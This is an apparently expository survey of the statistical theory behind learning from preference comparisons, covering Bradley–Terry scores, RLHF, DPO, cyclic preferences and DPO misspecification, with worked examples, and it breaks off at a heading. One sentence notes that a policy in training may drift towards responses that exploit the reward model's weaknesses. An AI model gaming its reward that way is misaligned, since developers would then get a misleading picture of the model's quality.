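# The theoretical foundations of learning from preference comparisons

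## What preference learning is, and what a settled theory of it would contain

Preference learning trains a model on judgements of the form "this response is better than that one". Developers of language models apply it late in training, when a model already writes fluent text, to bring its answers closer to what people want. Comparisons suit this purpose because people can often say which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write a good one themselves. They also suit matters of tone or taste, where there is no single correct answer.

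*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

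A single comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. It doesn't include the user's reason or the strength of the preference. The user may have preferred a response because it gave the correct name, advised them to check, or was fuller. Some collectors do ask about strength. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, but he adds that almost everyone reduces such judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

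Methods for learning from preference comparisons have multiplied since about 2017. But Zhang and Ranganath (ICML 2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that the field lacks the conceptual maturity of classification and density estimation. Researchers have many algorithms and evaluations, but they don't agree on what the algorithms estimate or which evaluation should count.

### What the older tasks have settled

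Classification means predicting a label from an input, such as whether an email is spam. Density estimation means learning the probability distribution that produced a set of examples. Language models do this in the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word of existing text. For both tasks, five questions have uncontroversial textbook answers.

The data are independent draws from the distribution of interest. The emails resemble those the filter will process, and the text is the kind the model should produce. The target of estimation is also clear. A classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input, or at least which label is more probable, and a density estimator estimates the density of the distribution.

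A classifier's user cares about its error rate, which is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a prediction switches between right and wrong. Practitioners therefore minimise a smooth surrogate, commonly the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Density estimation needs no surrogate, since the negative log-likelihood of the examples is already the natural measure of fit.

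*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows that in classification, for a suitable surrogate loss, a model whose expected surrogate loss is close to the lowest any function could achieve also has an error rate close to the lowest achievable. In density estimation, the gap between a model's expected loss and the lowest possible one equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the true probabilities to the model's. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and a model estimates that probability as 0.6. The model's expected loss is 0.632, the lowest possible is 0.611, and the difference of about 0.022 is the KL divergence. The divergence is zero only when the model's estimate is 0.7.

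Finally, one judges the result on fresh examples from the same distribution, by error rate or by log-likelihood.

A settled theory can still have results left to prove. Mohri and Zhong (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the classical guarantees assume the model can be any function, while real models come from a restricted family. But researchers in those fields agree on what the questions are, whereas researchers in preference learning often do not.

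| | Classification | Density estimation | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data come from | Labelled inputs like those the model will meet | Examples from the distribution to learn | Pairs of responses from sources that the collector chose, with labels from people who may disagree |
| What the model estimates | The probability of each label | The density | Depending on the author: a preference probability, a score for each response, a ratio of densities, or a model that generates responses |
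| Which loss to use | A surrogate for the error rate, commonly logistic | Negative log-likelihood | Logistic in most practice; squared, hinge and margin-based losses have their advocates |
| What a low loss guarantees | An error rate near the lowest that any function achieves | A small KL divergence from the truth | Correct rankings under some assumptions, nothing under others; accurate probabilities are a separate matter |
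| How to judge the result | Error rate on fresh examples | Log-likelihood of fresh examples | Ranking accuracy, average reward or win rate, which can disagree |

The sharpest disagreement is over the guarantee. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the classical result for logistic loss to comparisons, showing that a function whose loss is near the minimum over all functions predicts which response people prefer with near-optimal accuracy. Mohri and Zhong prove that no standard surrogate loss gives a meaningful guarantee for families of scoring functions with a property they attribute to neural networks. Both theorems can be true because they concern different families of functions. A separate question is which theorem describes a language model in training.

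### The distribution behind the comparisons

What are comparisons samples *of*? Zhang and Ranganath answer with a sampling distribution in four parts:

- a distribution over prompts, $p(x)$;
- a source for the first response, $p(y_0 \mid x)$;
- a source for the second response, $p(y_1 \mid x)$;
- a preference probability, $p(\ell \mid x, y_0, y_1)$, where the label $\ell$ marks the preferred response.

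The data collector chooses the prompts and the sources of both responses. In the South African example, one source was Flan-T5-XXL and the other was GPT-4. In many open datasets, a single model supplies both responses. The preference probability is the only part the collector cannot set, though the collector influences it by choosing the annotators and the setting they work in.

Maximum-likelihood training uses samples of what the model should imitate, while a preference comparison contains responses from two existing models, neither of which has to be worth imitating, and a judgment of which response is better. The goal of training is a good policy, a model that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt, but none of the responses in the dataset has to come from one.

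The preference probability, usually written $\eta(x, y, y')$, is the probability that an annotator, given prompt $x$, prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. A value of 0.6 may mean that six in ten annotators firmly prefer $y$, or that each annotator would choose $y$ 60% of the time. Most of the theory assumes reciprocity, which means that $\eta(x, y', y) = 1 - \eta(x, y, y')$.

Many datasets do not keep the order in which the annotator saw the responses. They store triplets of prompt, winner and loser. Since the winner always stands first in such a record, it may look as if the probability has gone missing. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show how to recover it. Let $P(x, y, y')$ be the probability of a record in which $y$ won and $y'$ lost. Then

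$$\eta(x,y,y') = \frac{P(x,y,y')}{P(x,y,y') + P(x,y',y)}.$$

Suppose 20 records compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and A wins 12 of them. The formula gives 12/20, or 0.6. How often A and B are compared does not affect this value, because that frequency multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The collector's choices of prompts and sources therefore determine which values of $\eta$ can be estimated from the data and how precisely, but not the values themselves. If the records never compare two responses, the formula gives 0/0, and the data contain no direct evidence about that pair.

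The triplet format loses information when reciprocity fails. If annotators choose A 70 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, and the two orders are equally common, the triplets show that A was chosen 60 per cent of the time but do not record the effect of position.

### From preference probabilities to scores

Nobody can collect a preference probability for every pair of responses. The standard way out is to suppose that each response has a single number attached, its score, and that scores determine all the probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model makes this precise. It assumes that the log-odds of a preference, the logarithm of $\eta/(1-\eta)$, equal the difference between the two scores:

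$$\log\frac{\eta(x,y,y')}{1-\eta(x,y,y')} = s(x,y) - s(x,y'), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta(x,y,y') = \sigma\big(s(x,y)-s(x,y')\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give log-odds of zero and a probability of one half.

An example from Zhang and Ranganath shows how restrictive the assumption is. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the odds are 0.6/0.4 and 0.7/0.3. Log-odds add along a chain, so these odds multiply, and the odds of A against C must be 3.5, a probability of about 0.778. Annotators who choose A over C 65 or 95 per cent of the time contradict the model, even though they rank the three responses in the same order.

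Scores of 0 for C, 0.847 for B and 1.253 for A fit the example, and the same scores with 10 added to each fit equally well. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons identify only differences between scores, so a score of 1.253 means nothing on its own.

To fit scores to data, one maximises the likelihood of the labels, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

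where $y_w$ is the winner of each comparison, $y_l$ the loser, and $r$ the fitted score. A record whose winner the scores favour with probability 0.6 adds 0.51 to the total, and one whose winner they favour with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. For language models, $r$ is usually a pretrained network whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They call that number a reward, because the next stage trains a policy to increase it.

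### From scores to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits such a reward model and then looks for a policy $\pi$ that obtains high reward without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training. For a given prompt the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

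with a positive constant $\beta$ that sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of this problem. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

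$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this expression for $r$ into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose the reference policy produces the three responses from before, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let $\beta = 1$. The exponentials of the scores are 3.5, 2.33 and 1. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, which sum to 1.9, so the optimal policy has probabilities of about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. It produces A and B equally often, although annotators prefer A to B, because the reference policy produces B more often than A. With $\beta = 0.5$ the reference policy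 has less influence, and the probabilities become about 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11.

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is out of reach for text. RLHF avoids the sum by searching for the optimum with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids it with algebra. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

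$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the policy's log-probability ratio to the reference. In the example with $\beta = 1$, A's probability has grown by a factor of 1.84 and B's by a factor of 1.23. The ratio of these factors is 1.5, which equals the odds that annotators prefer A to B. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the change of variables loses no expressive power, because for every reward function some policy yields the same reward differences. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a network of fixed size cannot represent every distribution.

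Two different properties called "calibration" apply to DPO, because it is trained on a surrogate loss and predicts probabilities. A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if its minimiser picks the response that annotators prefer more often. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, annotators prefer the first response in 70 per cent of the comparisons to which the model gives probability 0.7.

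### The theory that already existed

Psychologists and statisticians studied paired comparisons for most of a century before anyone trained a language model on them. Given that work, calling the theory of preference learning immature seems too broad.

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each item evokes an impression that varies at random, and that a person picks the item with the stronger impression. If the variation is Gaussian, preference probabilities follow a Gaussian curve rather than the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. The practical difference is small. If A is preferred to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, Thurstone's model gives a probability of 0.782 that A is preferred to C, and the Bradley–Terry model gives 0.778. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at the logistic version while rating chess players, in a paper that bibliographies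 date to 1928 or 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is named after them. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) explains that replacing Thurstone's Gaussian variation with double-exponential variation gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

R. Duncan Luce reached the same model in 1959 from an axiom about choice. Roughly, the relative chances of choosing A or B should not depend on what else is on offer. Every item then has a positive strength, and a person chooses it from any set with probability equal to its share of the total strength. With strengths of 3.5, 2.33 and 1, people choose A from all three 51 per cent of the time and B 34 per cent, the same ratio of 1.5 as when only A and B are on offer. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty such derivations.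 I. J. Good's 1955 derivation starts from the multiplication of odds. Another starts from the requirement that each player's number of wins should carry all the information about strength.

The theory of estimation is also well developed. Hamilton and colleagues cite a 1957 condition for the estimated strengths to be finite: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. Otherwise, an undefeated item would receive an infinite score. There are also lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed, as well as estimation algorithms. Researchers still study Zermelo's procedure for computing the scores. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) studies a family of variants, one of which typically converged much faster than the original in earlier experiments.

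Computer scientists developed a second body of theory, called learning to rank. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, define the ranking risk as the probability that a rule puts two random items in the wrong order. They show that under certain noise conditions the risk of a learned rule falls towards its minimum at fast rates, as it does in classification. Without such conditions, the typical bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ items, according to *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026). These results assume that each item has its own label, such as a relevance grade, and that the learner forms the pairs, so 1,000 graded items yield 499,500 pairs. This complicates applying them to preference datasets, which label only pairs and require another judgement for each further pair.

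Zhang and Ranganath's claim therefore holds if it is limited to generative models, as they intend, since they define preference learning as the alignment of *generative models* to comparisons. Wills and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that researchers understand consistency and calibration well for classification and ranking but have few comparable results for the objectives used on language models. Pukdee and colleagues caution that the older statistical theorems on recovering scores assume that true scores exist, which may not hold for data from annotators or AI labellers.

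### What changes when the output is a generative model

Rating chess players and rewarding a language model use the same formula under very different conditions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, illustrate the contrast with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of language models. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, with more than 26,000 for each model. The statistician has to estimate 130 numbers and never has to rate a model that has not been compared with others.

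In reward modelling, each response corresponds to a player and appears in only one comparison. A dataset with 100,000 responses therefore has 50,000 comparisons, while the lower bound for estimating a separate score for each response grows as $N\log N$ and is on the order of a million. The 1957 condition for finite maximum likelihood scores also fails, because no winner ever loses. If each response had a free score, maximum likelihood would push the winners' scores to infinity and give no information about anything else.

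When reward modelling works, it is because the network computes scores from a numerical representation of the prompt and the response instead of fitting each score separately, so evidence about one response also informs the scores of similar ones. Statisticians had a simple version by 1973, in which scores were weighted sums of known features. Sun and colleagues extend the theory to a small neural network on top of fixed representations and prove that its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that a true reward exists, that it varies smoothly with the representation, and that training comes close to the best fit available to the network. The first assumption is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the other two are hard to check for a large model.

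Training the policy also changes which responses the scores have to be right about, whereas a chess rating doesn't change the games it has to predict. Annotators judged responses from the old sources, but a policy in training soon produces different ones. Liu and colleagues warn that it may drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Rafailov and colleagues say that one reason for the KL term in the RLHF objective is to keep the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

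A policy must also divide its probability among all possible responses, including those that no annotator has seen. This difficulty does not arise in the theory of ranking, where only the order has to be right. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the dataset compares only A with B, a policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 attains the lowest possible DPO loss with $\beta = 1$. It halves A's probability and cuts B's to a third, and the ratio of those two factors is 1.5, exactly the odds that annotators give A over B. The RLHF optimum, with probabilities 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, attains the same loss, although the first policy produces C, the worst response, 80 per cent of the time. Comparisons that include C would distinguish the two policies, but a real prompt has more possible responses than anyone could compare.

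Wills and colleagues do not treat accuracy at ranking pairs as a complete measure of quality, noting that training can lower the probability of both responses in a pair while their ratio moves the right way. Zhang and Ranganath go further and reject ranking accuracy as a way to evaluate the model, because the stored pairs may consist of responses that the trained model hardly ever produces. They would judge the model by its win rate, the probability that an annotator prefers its response to one from a chosen opponent.

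## When a single score per response can represent the preferences

Whether any scores have differences equal to the log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, depends only on the preference probabilities, and there is a test that doesn't require finding the scores first. Fix a prompt, and write $f(y,y')$ for the log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. By reciprocity, $f(y',y) = -f(y,y')$. If every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, suitable scores exist exactly when

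$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0$$

for every three responses. Wills and colleagues give a short proof. If scores exist, the sum is $s(y_1)-s(y_2)+s(y_2)-s(y_3)+s(y_3)-s(y_1)$, and everything cancels. For the other direction, pick any response $y_0$ and define the score of each response as its log-odds against $y_0$, so that $s(y) = f(y,y_0)$. The condition for the triple $y, y', y_0$ reads $f(y,y') + s(y') - s(y) = 0$, which rearranges to $f(y,y') = s(y) - s(y')$.

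This version of the test needs a probability for every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a version for incomplete data: the log-odds must sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. For example, four responses compared in a ring contain no complete triple, but the test still applies to the loop they form. If the compared pairs form no loops, every set of probabilities has scores that reproduce it exactly. Datasets for reward modelling are usually like this, because each response appears in only one comparison. Such data cannot contradict the Bradley–Terry model if each response can have its own score. The model's assumption matters for predicting preferences in pairs that nobody compared.

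### Ordered preferences can fail the test

The condition rules out cycles, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because all three log-odds then have the same sign and cannot sum to zero. It also rules out many preferences with a consistent order. In the earlier case, annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7 and A to C with probability 0.65, so the sum around the triple is 0.405 + 0.847 − 0.619, or about 0.63, instead of zero.

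*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle (a cycle of majority preferences). This is true if the reward model only has to give the higher score to the response that most annotators prefer, but not if score differences have to reproduce the preference probabilities, as the logistic loss encourages.

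Because of the gap between the two requirements, the best-fitting scores can put responses in the wrong order even when every majority favours the better response. Xing constructs an example with three responses and a free constant. With the constant set to 0.4, annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.60, A to C with probability 0.60 and B to C with probability 0.88. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that annotators will choose B over A 53 per cent of the time, but they choose A 60 per cent of the time. The error arises because the best fit matches each response's average win rate. A's is 60 per cent, and B's is 64 per cent because it beats C so often.

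Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. In this account, the log-odds of a preference equal the true difference in value multiplied by a factor for how readily annotators notice it. If A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities above arise when B's advantage over C is obvious and A's larger advantage over C is subtle. If the factor were the same for all pairs, it would only rescale the scores, which would still represent the preferences. Disagreement between annotators is another cause of failure, discussed in the next section.

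### When winners and losers are independent

Pukdee and colleagues look for the condition in the records themselves. Suppose that, once the prompt is fixed, the winner and the loser of each record are independent draws from two distributions, $p_+$ for winners and $p_-$ for losers:

$$P(x,y^+,y^-) = P(x)\,p_+(y^+\mid x)\,p_-(y^-\mid x).$$

The odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are the frequency of records in which $y$ won and $y'$ lost, divided by the frequency of the reverse. Let $w(y)$ be the density ratio of a response, its probability under $p_+$ divided by its probability under $p_-$. Under independence the factor $P(x)$ cancels, and the odds are simply $w(y)/w(y')$. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference between two scores, so the Bradley–Terry model holds with

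$$s(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

A response has a high score if it turns up more often among winners than among losers. Say that losers are A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and that winners are A, B or C with probabilities 0.512, 0.341 and 0.146. The density ratios are 1.54, 1.02 and 0.44. The first is 1.5 times the second, so A beats B with probability 0.6, and the second is 2.33 times the third, so B beats C with probability 0.7. (A third of these records would compare a response with itself. They add a constant to the training loss and have no effect on the scores.)

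Independence between winners and losers guarantees that scores exist, but it isn't necessary. If the preference probabilities satisfy the Bradley–Terry model, then *some* distribution with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues construct one by drawing losers from any distribution that covers all the responses and drawing winners from the same distribution reweighted by $e^{s(x,y)}$. The winners and losers in the actual records may still be dependent. For example, if a dataset only ever compares A with B, scores can represent its one preference probability, even though the winner and the loser determine each other.

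A common way of making preference data breaks the independence condition. The developer edits a flawed response and records the edited text as the winner and the original as the loser. The winner shares most of its wording with the loser, so much of it can be predicted from the loser. Pukdee and colleagues regard such strong dependence as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data.

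In an extreme case, one editor turns A into B, another turns B into C, and a third turns C into A, all equally often. Each response supplies a third of the winners and a third of the losers, so its density ratio is 1 and its log-ratio score is 0. These equal scores would be correct if winners and losers were paired independently, because every preference would then be even. In the actual records, however, B always beats A, C always beats B, and A always beats C. All the information about these preferences is in how winners and losers are paired, and no set of scores can represent it because the preferences form a cycle.

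A developer can also make the winner and loser independent, for instance by drawing every winner from a strong model and, separately, every loser from a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model then holds by construction, but the score may not measure quality. It is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, so anything that makes a response more typical of the strong model raises it, including formatting habits that no reader cares about.

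Standard tests of conditional independence exist for simpler variables, but Pukdee and colleagues note that they may be difficult to apply to high-dimensional data such as text.

### What training finds when no scores fit

Training with the logistic loss returns scores whether or not any scores fit. Pukdee and colleagues show what those scores are. Collect all the records that compare the same two responses. A fraction $\eta$ of them favour $y$, and the model predicts $q = \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, so the average loss on this pair is

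$$-\eta\log q - (1-\eta)\log(1-q) = H(\eta) + \mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,q).$$

Here $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of the label, which the model cannot change, and $\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,q)$ is the KL divergence from the true probability to the predicted one. The full loss is the average of this sum over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Minimising it therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences in average KL divergence. If some Bradley–Terry model in the family fits exactly, the divergence reaches zero and training with unlimited data recovers the true probabilities. If none does, training converges to the nearest one, which depends on the pair frequencies.

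Their synthetic experiment tests this account in a setting where the true preferences are known. It uses 16 random vectors as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network computes the true scores. One set of preferences follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. To make the second set, they altered the probabilities so that no scores could fit them, while keeping the nearest Bradley–Terry model the same. They then trained a network of the same design on samples from each set.

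| Comparisons | Error in scores, Bradley–Terry data | Error in scores, altered data | Error in probabilities, Bradley–Terry data | Error in probabilities, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The score errors are root mean squares, measured against the scores of the nearest Bradley–Terry model, and they fall at a similar pace in both cases. The probability errors are average absolute differences. With 131,072 comparisons, the predictions for the altered preferences are still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 2.8 points for the unaltered ones. Someone who checked only whether the scores had converged would miss this larger error. The experiment confirms the mechanism on data built to display it, but doesn't show how large the error is for human preferences.

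### Measuring the failure

Wills and colleagues turn the condition on triples into a measure. Draw three responses to a prompt independently from the same distribution, add up the log-odds around the triple, square the sum, and average over prompts and draws:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(Y_1,Y_2)+f(Y_2,Y_3)+f(Y_3,Y_1)\big)^2\big].$$

They call this the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds for almost every pair that the distribution can produce.

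The measure leads to a bound on the excess logistic risk, which here means the model's expected loss minus the lowest loss that any function of a prompt and two responses could achieve. The first of the derivation's three steps is to find the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds in mean square. Each of these scores is the response's mean log-odds against a randomly drawn opponent. The residual is the log-odds minus the difference in scores.

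The second step relates the residual to triangle-curl. Score differences cancel around a triple, so the sum of the log-odds equals the sum of three residuals. Squaring that sum gives three squared terms, plus cross terms that average to zero. The mean squared residual is therefore $\mathcal{I}/3$.

The last step converts an error in log-odds into a loss. The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most 1/4, so an error of $e$ in the log-odds costs at most $e^2/8$. Putting these together, the structural part of the excess risk, which would remain with unlimited data and any score function one liked, is at most

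$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{I}}{3} = \frac{\mathcal{I}}{24}.$$

Restricting a model to a particular class of scores may increase its loss further, by at most one eighth of the mean squared gap between the best score differences in the class and those of the averaged scores.

Triangle-curl also gives a lower bound on the excess risk. If the true probabilities and all the probabilities that the model can predict lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess risk is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$. Without this limit on the probabilities, a large triangle-curl could occur with a tiny excess risk, because the logistic loss is almost flat for near-certain preferences. For example, predicting 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99 is an error of 2.3 in the log-odds, but it adds only about 0.014 nats (units of loss with natural logarithms) to the expected loss. The same log-odds error adds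 about 0.56 nats when the true probability is 0.5.

For example, suppose annotators' preferences form a cycle in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7, and responses are drawn uniformly and independently.

- The log-odds of each preference are 0.847, so the sum around the cycle is 2.542 and its square is 6.461. Three draws yield three different responses with probability 2/9, and when any response repeats the sum is zero. Triangle-curl is therefore 6.461 × 2/9, or about 1.436.
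- The three responses are in identical positions, so the best scores are equal and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair.
- Predicting 0.5 when the truth is 0.7 costs 0.082 nats. Two draws differ with probability 2/3, so the excess risk is about 0.055 nats.
- The upper bound is 1.436/24, or about 0.060. Taking $\delta$ just below 0.3, the lower bound is about 0.022.

The upper bound is close here because the probabilities are moderate. Earlier in 2026, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart) had proved a lower bound that also uses the squared sum around each triple but weights each triple by how uncertain its preferences are. It gives about 0.017 for this cycle, which makes it the weaker of the two lower bounds here, but it would be the stronger for a cycle whose probabilities were above 0.75.

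Triangle-curl can be higher for consistently ordered preferences than for preferences that form a cycle. Xing's three responses have a consistent order and a triangle-curl of about 0.89 under the same uniform sampling, while a true cycle with probabilities of 0.55 has a triangle-curl of only 0.08. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) makes the corresponding point about statistical tests. It splits preferences into a part that scores explain and a cyclic part. A detected lack of fit means that the cyclic part is not zero, but the preferences themselves form a cycle only where the cyclic part outweighs the part that scores explain.

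The theory also has conditions that real datasets may not meet. Wills and colleagues assume that both responses come from the same distribution, which excludes comparisons between two different models, such as the one between Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4. They also exclude preferences on which all annotators always agree, because the log-odds would be infinite.

### Why a larger network does not help

A larger reward model still assigns one number to each response, so the score differences around any three responses still sum to zero. In the 0.7 cycle, no network that outputs scores can do better than a coin toss. Wills and colleagues show that, for a standard type of neural network, the excess risk of the best network is at most $\mathcal{I}/24$, which does not depend on the network, plus a term that shrinks towards zero as depth and width grow. If the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1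 and the scores have a fixed limit on their size, the lower bound also applies, and increasing capacity cannot take the excess risk below it.

Even the first term of the bound may shrink slowly. If the averaged scores vary smoothly with an input of 100 dimensions, roughly doubling both depth and width lowers it by only about 5 per cent. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and networks may do better on text with a simpler structure.

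Dong and colleagues make the stronger claim that a richer numerical representation of the prompt and response, from which the network computes the score, can increase the excess loss. This loss splits exactly into two parts: the information lost because the representation treats different responses as the same, and the misfit between the scores and the preferences that remain visible. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second.

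In the 0.7 cycle, if the representation does not distinguish A from C, the visible preferences average out to 0.5, equal scores fit them perfectly, and the whole excess of 0.055 nats counts as lost information. If the representation distinguishes all three responses, no information is lost and the same 0.055 nats counts as misfit. In general, with unlimited data and no restriction on how the score depends on the representation, refining the representation cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because every score available before remains available. Dong and colleagues report that in experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Where each representation refines the one before, any rise in the total as detail increases must come from limits on the fitted scores or from how training finds them, rather than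 from the preferences becoming harder to represent.

Removing the requirement for a score difference does help, because a model that reads both responses together can predict any probability for each pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a compromise that adds a separate cyclic component to a Bradley–Terry component. The cyclic component is not a reward for single responses, however, so a developer can't simply train a policy to increase it.

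### When the policy is too limited to express the true reward

DPO can fail in a second way, even when the preferences satisfy the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. DPO uses the policy's log-probability ratios as scores, so it can only represent scores that some setting of the policy's parameters produces. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the true reward is not among these, DPO finds the closest reward that the policy can express, again measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

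They give an example with three responses, D, E and F, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes D more likely and E less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, where the three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

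Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between D and F. Annotators prefer D with log-odds of 1, and with $\beta = 1$ DPO matches this by setting $\theta$ to 1. The policy then produces D, E and F with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Fitting the comparison between D and F correctly has left E, the best response, with little probability, and the average reward falls to 1.85.

RLHF with an accurate reward model does much better with the same one-parameter policy, because it uses the reward of E and accounts for the effect of $\theta$ on all three responses. It ends with probabilities of about 0.09, 0.66 and 0.25 and an average reward of about 2.42. DPO and RLHF are equivalent if the policy can be any distribution, but here they differ even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. DPO's outcome also depends on which pairs the collector chose. If all three pairs were equally common,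 DPO would move $\theta$ in the right direction.

True scores exist in this example, so triangle-curl is zero throughout. A more flexible policy would solve the problem here, though it would not help with the 0.7 cycle. A reward model can be limited in the same way if its network is too small, but in RLHF the reward model and the policy are separate, so a limited policy does not distort the rewards.

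It isn't obvious how much this matters for large models. Gopalan and colleagues count every possible text as a response, so by their count any language model has far fewer parameters than responses. Some rewards are therefore out of reach for any model, but the rewards behind human preferences may not be among them.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable number, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that, near the reference policy, would not alter the RLHF solution. In tests on three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training condition. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on general preference data, scored 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions,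 compared with 27.1 with DPO and 25.4 before either. These results are consistent with limited policies being a real problem for DPO, although the extra numbers could also help for other reasons, such as reducing overfitting to individual comparisons.

### How far real comparisons depart from the model

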